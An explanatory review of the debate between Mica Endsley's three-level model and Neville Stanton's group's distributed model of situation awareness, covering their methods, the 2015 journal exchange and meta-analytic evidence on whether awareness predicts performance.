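# The debate between Mica Endsley and Neville Stanton over models of situation awareness

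## What is situation awareness, and how do the two models describe it?

Situation awareness (SA) means knowing what is going on in a changing situation, well enough to act in it. The term belongs to human factors, also called ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines and with each other. Pilots, air traffic controllers, surgeons and the commanders of fire crews all need SA. *What Really Is Going on?* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, 2007) dates the first serious interest in the idea to the First World War. But *State-of-Science*, a later review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, found that hardly anyone used the term in print before the late 1980s, when researchers began to publish on awareness in the cockpit.

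Mica Endsley, an American engineer, published the most widely used definition of situation awareness (SA) in 1988 and a full model in 1995. Neville Stanton, a British ergonomist, led the group that proposed a rival account in 2006. Paul Salmon and Guy Walker worked with him at Brunel University in London on research that the UK Ministry of Defence partly funded. The two sides disagree about whether SA belongs to a person, as Endsley holds, or to a whole system of people and equipment, as Stanton, Salmon and Walker hold.

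### Endsley's three-level model

The 1988 definition has three parts, which became the levels of Endsley's model. A person perceives "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehends what they mean, and projects what they will do in the near future.

When a driver on a motorway sees brake lights ahead and reads the speedometer, that is level 1, perception. At level 2, comprehension, the driver relates those facts to a goal, such as not hitting anything, and realises that the gap is too short for this speed. At level 3, projection, the driver predicts that at this speed the car will reach the queue in a few seconds. The driver then decides whether to brake or change lanes, and acts. The action changes the situation, which gives the driver something new to perceive, so the model has a feedback loop from action to the environment.

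Endsley treats decisions and actions as separate from SA, so a driver can understand the situation perfectly and still brake badly. She also distinguishes SA, which is a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, which is the process of reaching that state.

Endsley argued in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) that attention and working memory limit how much SA a person can reach. Nobody can watch every dial at once, and working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, is small. Goals and mental models help people get around these limits. Goals guide where people look. A mental model is long-term knowledge of how some kind of system behaves, and it lets an experienced pilot who sees the airspeed falling in a climb know what comes next without working it out. Training, workload, display design and the amount of automation also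 affect SA.

The numbering suggests that people go through the levels in order, from 1 to 3. One of the disputes in 2015 was over whether the model actually implies this.

Endsley extended the model to teams early on, defining team SA in 1989 as the degree to which every member has the SA that his or her responsibilities require. By this standard, a team falls short if the co-pilot lacks a fact that the co-pilot's job demands, even when the captain knows it. Shared SA is narrower. It is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the elements where their SA requirements overlap, and their awareness of everything else can differ.

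How much team members' situation awareness should overlap depends on their roles. Endsley, Hansman and Farley (1998), in *Shared Situation Awareness in the Flight Deck-ATC System*, compared what airline pilots and air traffic controllers each need to know. Traditionally, controllers kept aircraft apart and pilots followed their instructions, so pilots had little need for the controller's picture of the traffic. Collision-avoidance alarms and new cockpit displays were giving pilots more say, which increased the need for a common picture. Endsley's side was not asking, at least here, for everyone to know the same things, although its critics later attacked "sharing" in rather broad terms.

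### Distributed situation awareness

Stanton's group changed the unit of analysis (what a study describes and measures) to the sociotechnical system, meaning people and technology working together within an organisation and its rules. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) defines distributed situation awareness (DSA) as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". The knowledge can be in someone's head, on a display or in a checklist, and it becomes active when the task requires it.

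Much of this comes from Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied how crews share the work of remembering and calculating with their instruments, which he called distributed cognition. In his best-known example, an airliner coming in to land has to slow from 245 knots to 227, then 177, 152 and finally 128, and at each step the crew changes the shape of the wing by moving its flaps or slats. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots look them up in a booklet. They then mark the speeds on the airspeed dial with small movable pointers called speed bugs, so nobody has to remember the numbers.

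Stanton and Salmon use this case against the individual view. Stanton and colleagues write that the pilots would be unable to give those speeds from memory if an experimenter asked, and they question whether that means the pilots' SA is poor. The question is a good one, but the test is hypothetical, and a tester who had first worked out what the pilots need to keep in mind might never ask for the speeds.

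The other source is the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, from 1976. A person approaches the world with a schema, a mental template built from experience. The schema directs where the person looks, and what the person finds changes the schema, which then directs the next look. Kip Smith and Peter Hancock applied this to SA in 1995 and concluded that awareness arises in the interaction between a person and the world. Stanton's group extended the idea from one person to a system.

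Stanton and his colleagues used a fire as their example in 2006. A handheld gas analyser measures fumes, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter, recognises the danger and decides to get out. The incident commander, who has not been told about the gas, sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

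Stanton and colleagues drew six tenets from cases like this:

- Human and non-human agents both hold SA.
- Different agents have different views of the same scene.
- Whether those views overlap depends on the agents' goals.
- Agents can communicate without words, as the firefighter did in the doorway.
- SA holds loosely connected parts of a system together.
- One agent can make up for a loss of SA in another.

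The first tenet caused the most trouble, though it is weaker than it sounds. The 2006 paper credits devices with SA at least in the sense that they are "holders of contextually relevant information". A thermometer would qualify, because the device does not have to understand anything. The paper also draws on Endsley more than the later dispute suggests. It proposes that the analyser might be perceiving, the firefighter comprehending and the commander projecting, which spreads her three levels over three agents. It accepts that existing theories already dealt very well with individuals, but denies that adding up separate analyses of the people in a system can produce an analysis of the system.

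The group later called the exchanges between agents "transactions". In a transaction, one agent passes awareness-related information to another, and the awareness of both changes as a result. Transactions can occur between two people, between a person and an artefact (a made object such as a display or an autopilot), or between two artefacts.

On the DSA account, agents need compatible SA, meaning different understandings that fit together well enough for the joint task. Salmon and colleagues compare the agents to cogs in a machine. Each agent has to mesh with its neighbours but does not need to know about every other agent. It also helps if agents know who knows what, which the 2006 paper calls "meta-SA". The paper even argues that the links in the network matter more than the nodes.

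### How each side collects its data

Endsley measures situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she described in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). The experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the displays and asks the participant questions such as "What is your altitude?" or "Which aircraft will you have to deal with next?" Then the simulation resumes. Because the simulator records the true state at the freeze, the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong. The method needs a task that can be stopped, and someone must decide beforehand what the participant ought to know.

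A propositional network is a diagram of the concepts in use in a system and the links between them. Building one does not involve freezing a simulation or marking anyone's answers. For the 2006 paper, the researchers studied the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, in simulators at a Royal Navy school. An observer sat behind an officer and plugged into the console to hear the radio traffic. The researchers also interviewed an expert about the goals, cues and options at each decision. They reduced the answers to their content words, so that a remark about the nature of the threat, the available intelligence and the climate became "threat", "intelligence" and "weather". They then joined these "knowledge objects" with labelled links such as "has", "knows" or "causes". The network had 64 objects, and the researchers counted the 12 with five or more links as central. They also recorded which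 objects were active in each of seven phases of the operation, from planning to engaging targets.

Stanton and his colleagues describe such a network as the "ideal" collection of knowledge for a mission, and say it is probably best drawn up afterwards. It therefore shows the knowledge the system needs. Showing that a particular officer knew something at a given moment requires further evidence.

The network is part of Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), the group's wider method. EAST also includes a task network, which shows how the agents' goals relate, and a social network, which shows who communicates with whom.

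### One instruction, two pilots

Stanton and colleagues use an instruction from air traffic control to a crew as one of their examples to explain transactions. The controller might tell the crew to descend from 10,000 feet to 6,000. Both pilots receive the same words, but one has to fly the aircraft while the other watches the systems and talks to the controller.

A researcher using the three-level model would assess each pilot separately. At level 1, the researcher would check whether the pilot knows the new altitude, the present altitude and the rate of descent. At level 2, the question is whether the pilot understands that the aircraft must descend 4,000 feet, and how much time it has to do so. Endsley and colleagues found that pilots need this sort of information to comply with a clearance, and that controllers rarely tell them the time available. At level 3, the researcher would check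 whether the pilot can say if the aircraft will level off when it should. To test all this, the researcher would freeze the simulator partway through the descent, question both pilots and score their answers. Comparing their answers on items both need to know, such as the cleared altitude, gives a measure of shared SA. SA fails when a pilot doesn't know, or is wrong about, something that pilot's role requires. If both pilots wrongly believe the clearance was to 8,000 feet, they both have poor SA even though they agree.

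A DSA researcher would include the controller, the altitude selector (the panel where the crew enters the target altitude) and the autopilot. The researcher would use transcripts of the radio and cockpit talk, plus interviews with the crew, to draw a network of objects such as "clearance", "altitude" and "descent rate", mark which agent uses which, and trace the transactions: controller to crew, crew back to controller, pilot to selector, selector to autopilot. A failure is a missing or faulty transaction, or a set of incompatible views. For example, the pilot monitoring might correctly read back 6,000 while the pilot flying enters 8,000. The controller then expects the aircraft to level off at 6,000, but the autopilot will level it off at 8,000. If the pilot monitoring notices and speaks up, one agent has made up for another's loss of SA.

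Both researchers would catch that mistake, provided the one using SAGAT had thought to ask about the selector. They would disagree about a pilot monitoring who cannot recall the selected altitude once the screens go blank, but could have read it off the selector at any time. SAGAT scores this as an error. On the DSA account there may be nothing wrong, since the system still holds the altitude and the pilot knows where to find it. The DSA approach has the opposite weakness, because a network can show every agent using "altitude" without showing whether the pilot flying had the right altitude in mind.

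### The criticism before 2015

In 2008, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed models of individual and team SA in *What really is going on?* and concluded that distributed approaches were the most suited to "real world, collaborative environments". Their own model was among those they reviewed. In the shorter 2007 conference version, however, they called Endsley's three-level model simple and intuitive, and said that no other model does as much for people who want to measure SA, design training or improve a system.

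The reviewers objected that Endsley calls SA a product, separate from the process that creates it, yet defines it in terms of perception, comprehension and projection, which sound like processes. They repeated Smith and Hancock's complaint that the model rests on ideas, such as mental models, that psychologists have not properly defined. They also thought the model was too static for something that changes from moment to moment. Because it takes the point of view of a single operator, they argued, adding shared SA on top may oversimplify what goes on in a team. Their practical objection was that nobody can freeze a military operation spread over great distances to ask questions.

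Two years later, in *Is situation awareness all in the mind?*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2010) turned this into a question about the discipline itself. In their account, psychologists locate SA in people's minds and study the individual, engineers locate it in the world and study the objects and displays people use, and systems ergonomists locate it in the interaction between the two and study the whole sociotechnical system. They concluded that the third view gave the most comprehensive explanation of what researchers had observed in such systems, and that sociotechnical theory offered a way to align all three. They also said the psychological view treats team SA as simply the sum of individual SA. Endsley rejected this description of her position in 2015.

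## What did Endsley argue in 2015, and how was she answered?

In March 2015 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted an issue to situation awareness. Endsley opened it with *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, other researchers commented, and Endsley replied at the end. Her two papers filled 40 of the issue's about 110 pages, going by the page numbers listed by her company, SA Technologies. The commentary by Stanton, Salmon and Walker (2015), *Let the Reader Decide*, was seven pages long.

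Endsley mainly argued that her critics had attacked a model she never proposed, and she called their criticisms fallacies. She also criticized the rival models, including DSA. Her clearest supporter was Christopher Wickens, a psychologist known for his work on attention. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness: Its Applications and Its Fuzzy Dichotomies*, agreed with her about the fallacies and strongly endorsed SA as a useful idea in applied work, but he wanted more discussion of some boundaries, such as the one between SA and the decisions that follow from it.

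The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society announced the issue with a list of open questions, published by Medical Xpress as *Reflections on current state of situation awareness topic of JCEDM special issue* (2015). One question, central to much of the debate, was how far SA is "awareness in the head" and how far it is awareness of where to look.

### Do three levels mean three steps?

Critics had read Endsley's levels of perception, comprehension and projection as steps that a person works through in order. She denied this, arguing that the levels rank how far a person's understanding goes and that a person can move between them in either direction. Stanton, Salmon and Walker replied that she had herself called perception the "first step", both in her 1995 paper and in the textbook she published with Debra Jones in 2012.

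The levels of situation awareness can be ranked even if they don't always occur in that order. Suppose a driver knows that traffic backs up behind a certain bend every morning. The driver predicts the queue, slows down, and only then looks for brake lights. Here the driver used projection first, to decide what to look for. The ranking still makes sense, because a driver who can say where the queue will be in ten seconds understands more than one who has only noticed some red lights.

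This defence of Endsley's predates 2015. SA Technologies slides from a talk around 2000 already show goals and SA influencing each other. Goals select a mental model, which directs attention and supplies comprehension and projection, and the resulting SA helps select the next goal. The slides also list an "interplay" of data-driven and goal-driven processing. Processing is data-driven when an alarm catches a pilot's eye and goal-driven when the pilot is looking for the runway.

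Endsley was right that her model is not linear, but her critics were right that the wording suggests a sequence, because she numbered the three levels and called the first one a first step. Stanton and colleagues conceded the main point in their 2017 review, where they wrote that "the model is not linear" and called the linear reading a frequent misconception, though one that the numbering had encouraged.

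Stanton and colleagues kept a narrower objection. Endsley wrote in 1995 that people typically work in a closed loop, taking in information, acting, and then checking the result. Stanton and colleagues replied that in much skilled behaviour, people act before the information arrives. An experienced driver on a familiar road needs very little input, and can drive on expectation even when the road has changed. Operators make the same kind of mistake when they act as though a machine is in one mode while it is in another. But the review also grants that Endsley's model has room for misleading expectations, so the remaining difference is mainly one of emphasis.

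### Is the model static, or confined to the head?

Endsley rejected the complaint that her model was static, replying that it contains "a dynamic feedback loop" between the person and the environment. Roel van Winsen and Sidney Dekker, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, called this a 1950s idea of dynamics that still relied on static boxes and arrows.

A better version of the complaint, which goes back to Smith and Hancock, is that people help to make the situations they have to understand. A pilot who turns to avoid a storm now has different traffic ahead and less fuel. Good SA should therefore lead to a better situation, and Stanton and colleagues argued in 2017 that individual models often have trouble explaining this. Endsley's diagram allows for it, since actions feed back into the environment, but doesn't explain much about how one situation turns into the next.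 This gap is a less serious fault than being static.

The other charge was that Endsley's model places SA entirely in the head. She answered that it is not a "strictly in the head" model, and display design, complexity and automation do affect SA in it. Van Winsen and Dekker replied that it is still a largely in-the-head model, because its diagram reduces the whole environment to a single arrow pointing at the SA box. They traced this to Descartes's separation of mind from matter in the seventeenth century. In their reading, Endsley treats awareness as a mirror of the outside world, and talk of "complete" or "accurate" SA makes sense only if one accepts that view.

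This criticism seems overdone. If a pilot says the aircraft is at 8,000 feet and it is at 6,000, the pilot is wrong, whatever one's theory of mind and matter. But how closely a person's picture matches the situation is a less reliable guide to how good that picture is. Stanton and colleagues point to research on expert memory, including work on chess players, in which experts group many details into a few meaningful chunks. An expert's picture may therefore match the scene less closely, item by item, than a cruder and more literal one would. Endsley has a partial answer, because her second and third levels concern meaning and prediction, but a list of questions about individual facts could still underestimate the expert's awareness.

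Van Winsen and Dekker also discounted the large body of data behind the three-level model, arguing that a popular model creates the demand for data and sets the criteria for judging it. This argument has some merit, but it applies to any model, since researchers who look for transactions between agents will also find them.

John Flach, a psychologist at Wright State University, made a related argument in more careful terms in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015). He contrasted two views of how mind and situation fit together. The "dyadic" view concentrates on structures in the mind and ends up treating mind and matter as two separate systems. The "triadic" view treats the mind as a means of adapting to what a situation demands, so that the two form one system. For example, an altitude of 3,000 feet means one thing over the sea and another over mountains, and a researcher who studied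 only the pilot's memory of the number would miss why it matters. Endsley could reply that understanding what the altitude means is part of what she calls comprehension. In that case, they would differ mostly about whether a study should start with the pilot's knowledge or with the demands of the flight.

Dan Chiappe, Thomas Strybel and Kim-Phuong Vu contributed a "situated" account, in which people keep some information in mind and rely on their surroundings for the rest. Endsley accepted that operators set up reminders and shortcuts in their workplaces, but argued that these "do not constitute SA". This is a real disagreement, because the two accounts differ on whether a pilot's knowing exactly where to find a number, without knowing the number itself, counts as SA.

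### Can a display be aware?

Endsley criticized DSA bluntly: "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else." She accused Salmon and his colleagues of confusing SA with its sources, such as displays and computers. In her view, a display provides information, and the person who takes it in becomes aware.

The DSA group answers that their unit of analysis is the system. They want to know how people and equipment together keep up with events, so they include a speed bug that holds a landing speed in the analysis, along with the pilot who set it.

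Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "situation awareness" (SA). One researcher could write that the speed bug has SA of the landing speed, and another that it shows the landing speed, and we couldn't tell which of them was right by observing the cockpit. Other people use the term loosely without much harm. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires most passenger airliners to carry a "terrain situational awareness display", meaning a display that helps the crew know where the ground is.

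Endsley's position is also less absolute than that sentence suggests. She added that an artefact could have SA if it were "a cognizant and independent decision maker". Her publication list for 2011 includes a conference paper with Jones and Connors, *A Framework for Representing Agent and Human Situation Awareness*, and a keynote on building models of SA "from humans to computers". She seems not to have objected in principle to talking about SA in a machine that makes decisions.

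This exposes a weakness in the DSA vocabulary. An autopilot acts on the altitude it holds, so a wrong number can move the aircraft without anybody reading it, whereas a booklet of landing speeds has no effect until someone reads it. Calling both agents with SA hides this difference, which a designer needs to know about.

The substantive dispute is about what to investigate. A researcher who studies the person is interested in equipment for what the person learns from it, while a DSA researcher is also interested in what one piece of equipment passes to another. Paul Salmon made the practical case for the DSA approach in HindSight (2021), an aviation safety magazine. He wrote that in recent road and aviation incidents, automation had not been "aware" of something it needed to be aware of, or had not passed critical information to the people involved. He blamed designers for not thinking through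 what information the automation requires.

It is sensible to advise designers to list the information the automation needs as carefully as they list what the pilot needs, and this advice doesn't depend on the contested word. Endsley could accept it, but she could not accept that a pilot's ignorance stops mattering because the equipment had the information. She thought DSA led to that conclusion.

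### Is it enough for awareness to be somewhere in the system?

Stanton's group calls SA an "emergent property" of a system, a property of the whole that comes from the way its parts interact, as a traffic jam comes from the way cars move. Endsley took this to imply that SA is good enough as long as it is "distributed somewhere in the system". If so, DSA would absurdly count a system's SA as good enough even if two aircraft were on a collision course and the controller knew but neither crew did.

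Van Winsen and Dekker replied that Endsley had misunderstood emergence. In their view, awareness arises as people and machines work together, so it makes no sense to think of it as a stock held in one part of the system. Stanton and colleagues in the DSA group gave a more concrete condition in 2017, writing that the agents' different views have to connect so that "the appropriate information is given to the right agent at the right time". A controller who notices a collision course but tells no one does not meet this condition.

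Stanton and colleagues apply this condition in their analysis of Air France flight 447. In 2009 the airliner was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its pitot tubes, the external probes that measure airspeed. The tubes sent false readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew took over without understanding why. The aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean. Stanton and colleagues argue that the system lost SA, beginning with a faulty exchange between two pieces of equipment, whereas a conventional account is that the pilot flying lost it. They accept that there was a network of information on board, but say that key agents used different and incompatible parts of it. Their criticism implies that having information somewhere in the system is not enough.

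So Endsley's charge does not apply to DSA, at least as Stanton and colleagues stated it in 2017. But to say that the right agent did not get the right information in time, a researcher has to know who needed what, and when. This is very close to what Endsley calls SA requirements, which she works out separately for each role. Stanton and colleagues' answer also relies on a standard of correctness. They criticise individual models for assuming that there is a ground truth to know and an expert standard to judge people by, and they say that many tasks have no such standard. But their own account of flight 447 depends on the airspeed data being false and the pilot's response being wrong.

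### A usable method and a new paradigm?

Endsley doubted that DSA had a usable method. Stanton's group pointed to EAST, which was a good answer to that narrow question. EAST uses ordinary data from communication logs, transcripts and interviews, and by 2017 researchers had applied DSA in energy distribution, emergency services, road and rail transport, and at sea.

How usable each method is depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between two cockpit displays can use SAGAT to score how well informed each one leaves pilots. EAST maps who uses and passes on which information, which is more help to someone trying to find out why a warning never reached the person who needed it.

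Stanton and colleagues also made a much larger claim in 2015, writing that DSA presents "a new paradigm", that a "groundswell of studies" was tipping the balance of evidence towards it, and that "paradigm owners tend to resist change". The language comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In a paradigm shift, as Kuhn described it, scientists give up one framework for another after meeting problems that the old one cannot solve.

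That had not happened by 2015, and it is hard to find signs of it since. The DSA group's own 2017 review lists 2,253 citations for Endsley's model and 239 for the 2006 DSA paper. Endsley had a long head start, but researchers were still citing her model several times as often each year. Practice also leaned toward Endsley's model. In its 2011 flight-test standards, the Federal Aviation Administration expects a pilot to be able to tell the examiner, at any moment, the current and future status of the flight, which is individual SA, including projection. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) opens its chapter on SA with Endsley's 1988 definition, although this is weaker evidence because she chaired the committee.

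The remark about owners doesn't help the case either. Endsley had a company and a career invested in the three-level model, but Stanton's group also had its own model and method to promote. These interests don't affect whether the levels are linear, and by her opponents' later account, Endsley was right about that.

One could more safely claim that ergonomists were paying more attention to whole systems, and that DSA let them keep using the concept of SA as they did so. Not everyone who favoured a systems approach wanted to keep SA, however. In a parallel exchange in another journal, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) defended the concept against Dekker in *Broken components versus broken systems*.

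### Was the 2017 review a truce?

Endsley's *Final Reflections* closed the exchange in the March issue, and that year she also published a paper in *Cognition, Technology & Work* whose title calls SA "operationally necessary and scientifically grounded". The other side's next major statement, a 2017 review in *Ergonomics*, was more conciliatory. Stanton, Salmon and Walker wrote it with Peter Hancock and Eduardo Salas, who had proposed a model of team SA in 1995. They regretted that the debate had been adversarial and at times pejorative, and concluded that no theory is best for everything.

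Stanton and colleagues proposed matching the model to the problem. An individual model is enough if the task is stable, concerns one person and has an accepted right way of doing it, as when a pilot works through pre-flight checks with a checklist. They recommended a systems model for tasks that involve many people and machines and have no fixed standard. They applied this to the landing with the speed bugs. Questioning the pilots would show that they know the flap and slat settings, which are the same on every approach, but not the speeds. A systems analysis would show that the pilots know the settings, the bugs mark the speeds, and the landing depends on combining the two.

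This division of labour is reasonable, but its terms favour the systems approach. The authors say that a more systemic model can cover more of the problem space, and that the other models may merely be more convenient. They also describe the discipline's whole paradigm as shifting towards systems. Yet their comparison of the models lists "internal information processing by individuals" as absent from the systems approach. Some problems are about exactly this processing, so a model that leaves it out cannot have the widest scope in every sense.

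Stanton and colleagues try to fill the gap with schemata. Their list of DSA tenets had grown from six in 2006 to eight, and one of the additions concerns "genotype" schemata, which a person builds up over years of experience, and "phenotype" schemata, which are active during a particular task. They suggest that noise and buffeting on flight 447 may have triggered a schema for flying too fast, so the pilot climbed to slow down. This explanation is plausible, and it is about one man's thinking. They acknowledge as much when they write that DSA periodically has to go back to the individual.

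The review also does not test its rule for matching models to problems. The rule is sensible, but the review explicitly did not set out to dissect the empirical science, so it includes no comparison showing that the recommended model does better.

Endsley was not among the authors, and she did not adopt their scheme. In a 2021 chapter that SA Technologies lists as *Situation Awareness in Teams*, she restated her own account of teams, built from the SA requirements of each role and the devices, mechanisms and processes that help a team to meet them. She still held that teams need shared SA on the information relevant to more than one member. She counted a shared display as a device that helps people to become aware, and attributed the awareness to the people.

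## What does the evidence say about measuring awareness and predicting performance?

If Endsley is right, what a pilot knows when the simulator freezes should help predict how well the pilot flies. Stanton's group would expect a team's success to depend more on how information moves between its people and equipment. Researchers have tested Endsley's idea far more often than Stanton's, but the evidence for each is weaker than its supporters tend to suggest.

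### The teams that scored best with voice alone

In 2009, Guy Walker and colleagues reported the experiment that Stanton's group uses most against individual measurement. Teams whose members were in different places planned a simulated mission using voice alone, voice and video, voice and shared data, or all three. SAGAT scores were best with voice alone.

Stanton's group attributes the low scores to where the information was stored. People who can only talk have to remember what they hear, while people with a shared data screen can look things up and so remember less. SAGAT blanks the screen, so the people who relied on it score lower. On this reading, the low scores reflect the method, and the better-equipped teams may have been working well.

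Someone defending SAGAT could accept all of that and still think the scores matter. Because the displays are blank, SAGAT measures what people know without their tools. They will need that knowledge if the data link fails, and they need some of it to notice that a display is wrong. It is also possible that video and data distracted teams from the mission. In that case, the better-equipped teams really were less aware, as their SAGAT scores indicated.

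Critics have long worried that scores on freeze-probe methods such as SAGAT depend on memory, and Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) include this concern in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. This is good evidence against the idea that SAGAT just picks out people with good memories, but it doesn't address the Stanton group's argument about what people bother to remember when a screen can store the information for them.

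Another method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), avoids part of the problem. Operators answer questions while the task continues and the displays stay on, and researchers time each answer. A pilot who knows where to find the altitude would do well on SPAM. But Endsley found that SPAM detected an expected difference in awareness, for example between two displays, in only 64% of studies, compared with about 85% for SAGAT. SPAM also harmed performance or added to workload in six of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for this found any harm.

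An experiment by CNA, an American research organisation, suggests that shared displays don't always leave people knowing less, which is a reason not to generalise from the voice-only result. Six four-person teams played simple games with different combinations of communication and shared visual display. Both communication and the display had a statistically significant effect on the teams' ability to develop shared awareness, and real-time text chat did about as well as voice. Six teams is a small sample, though each team played the games in a different order to control for learning.

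### Does distributed awareness go with team success?

The most direct evidence for DSA comes from Linda Sorensen's work with Stanton. In *Y is best*, Sorensen and Stanton (2013) studied how a team's organisational structure, which determines who communicates with whom, affects its DSA and performance. In a five-person Y, for example, one member has links to three others, and one of those three passes messages to the fifth. Sorensen and Stanton found that structure was related to performance and that DSA correlated positively with task success.

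Sorensen's thesis at the University of Southampton describes the correlation with good performance as strong and positive, and with poor performance as moderate and negative. In its case studies, the more effective teams communicated a lot and had a different pattern of transactions from the less effective ones. The DSA account predicts this, which partly answers the complaint that DSA only redescribes events after they have happened.

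Causation is much harder to establish. The thesis reports that organisational structure appeared to mediate the link between DSA and performance. A structure that gets messages quickly to the person who decides could raise both the DSA score and the team's results, without one causing the other. A talkative team may also appear to have more DSA simply because it gives researchers more material for their network.

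The Y's success may not be general either. In *Investigating information-processing performance of different command team structures*, Stanton, Rothrock and colleagues compared the chain, the Y, the circle, the wheel and a structure in which everyone is connected. They varied how familiar the situation was, how fast it changed and how good the available information was. The five structures did not generally perform as expected from the literature on teams. This doesn't refute the 2013 correlation, but the correlation isn't enough to justify reorganising a headquarters.

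Kitchin and Baber (2016), in *A comparison of shared and distributed situation awareness in teams*, came closer to testing the two sides' ideas about teams against each other. Their participants had to find a "rogue" vehicle in road traffic. Teams were less accurate when each member had a different view than when all members saw the same information in the same format. This is weak evidence against DSA, because DSA's supporters recommend different views for people with different jobs, and here everyone was looking for the same vehicle. Endsley would also expect people with the same requirements to benefit from the same picture.

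*A comparison of shared and distributed situation awareness in teams* used computer models in which the "expertise" of simulated team members affected both how they communicated and how they performed. If real teams are like this, some of the link between communication and success may be due to skill.

Stanton's group also has evidence from an Army field trial of a £2.4 billion planning system. Observers at such a trial can find faults before an army relies on the system, such as a report arriving late or two officers working from different versions of a plan. But without a comparison group of similar staff planning the same operation with the old equipment, the trial can't show whether the new system made planning better or worse. It also can't show that improving DSA would have produced better plans, since training or time pressure might explain the same faults.

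### How well do individual scores predict performance?

Many more studies support the case for individual measures. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, describe Endsley's 2021 review as a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 243 studies. They report that 89% of the studies using objective measures found that SA predicted performance, with a mean correlation of .46.

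A correlation of 1 means two things rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other. The square of .46 is about .21, so by this estimate SA accounts for about 21% of the variation in performance. The other 79% is due to everything else, including skill, luck and measurement error.

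Endsley's model does not imply that SA will predict performance perfectly, because it separates SA from decisions and actions. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) write in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that good SA should raise the probability of good performance but does not guarantee it. An expert can also perform adequately for a while with poor SA.

The more serious problem is how Endsley arrived at .46. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined the 46 papers in the part of the review on predicting performance. The .46 therefore comes from at most 46 papers, not all 243 studies. Most of these papers reported several correlations, because the researchers had compared several measures of SA with several measures of performance. Endsley counted a paper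 as fully predictive if at least one correlation was positive and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Endsley then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

Both steps raise the result. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that if the true correlation is .29, a single test with 24 participants, the median in these papers, has a 41% chance of being significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%, with three tests (the median number) and about 93% with five. So a fairly modest relationship would produce roughly the reported finding that 89% of studies were "predictive".

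Averaging only the correlations that are significant or nearly significant can also inflate the result. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about .34 to be significant on the test Endsley used, or about .27 to be nearly significant. If every correlation below .27 is left out, the average will be at least .27, even if the true correlation is .2.

Bakdash and colleagues could use 38 of the papers, which reported 241 correlations. Just over half (124) failed the filter. The mean of all 241 was .29, and an estimated 92% were below .46. Removing the filter made less difference to SPAM than to SAGAT, so SAGAT's small lead over SPAM as a predictor may not be real.

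Even .29 could be too high, because Bakdash and colleagues found 139 further results, in 14 papers, that researchers had clearly tested but either left out or described only as not significant. However, to stay close to Endsley's set, they kept ten papers in which researchers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. They say their reanalysis isn't a systematic review.

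A meta-analysis led by Jonathan Bakdash, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, combined 678 correlations between SA and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA (Bakdash et al., 2021). The mean correlation was .26.

| Analysis | What went into the average | Mean correlation | Share of variation in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley, 2021 | Significant and nearly significant results only | .46 | 21% |
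| Bakdash and colleagues, 2020 | All 241 reported results from 38 of the same papers | .29 | 8% |
| Bakdash, 2021 | 678 results from 77 papers | .26 | 7% |

The plausible range for an individual result around that last average was −.15 to .60, so SA predicts performance well in some settings and not at all in others. The authors concluded that improving SA may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories of SA may need revising.

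Endsley and Sasangohar reasonably object that this work doesn't account for which aspects of SA should logically relate to which aspects of performance. There is no reason to expect a pilot's knowledge of the fuel state to predict how smoothly the pilot lands, and averaging in many such pairs would make SA look less useful than it is. But researchers need to choose the relevant pairs before seeing the results, and Endsley's filter selected them afterwards, by keeping those in which SA predicted performance. The true figure for relevant pairs may well be above .26, but .46 is not a sound estimate of it.

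A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. It also found a positive association between SA and task performance, which was moderate in size. If a new display raises SAGAT scores, that is encouraging, but these correlations aren't strong enough to assume that people will do the job better with it, so it makes sense for designers to measure performance as well.

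### Do weak correlations discredit the concept?

Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma used the low correlations in a broader attack on their own field, *Ergonomics & Human Factors: Fade of a Discipline* (2024). According to Endsley and Sasangohar, de Winter and Eisma argued that the discipline relies on invalid constructs and theories, and gave SA as an example. They cited Bakdash's work and a 2004 critique by Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. Endsley and Sasangohar accused them of cherry-picking and of ignoring Endsley's meta-analysis, and said that Raja Parasuraman, Christopher Wickens and Thomas Sheridan had "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique in 2008.

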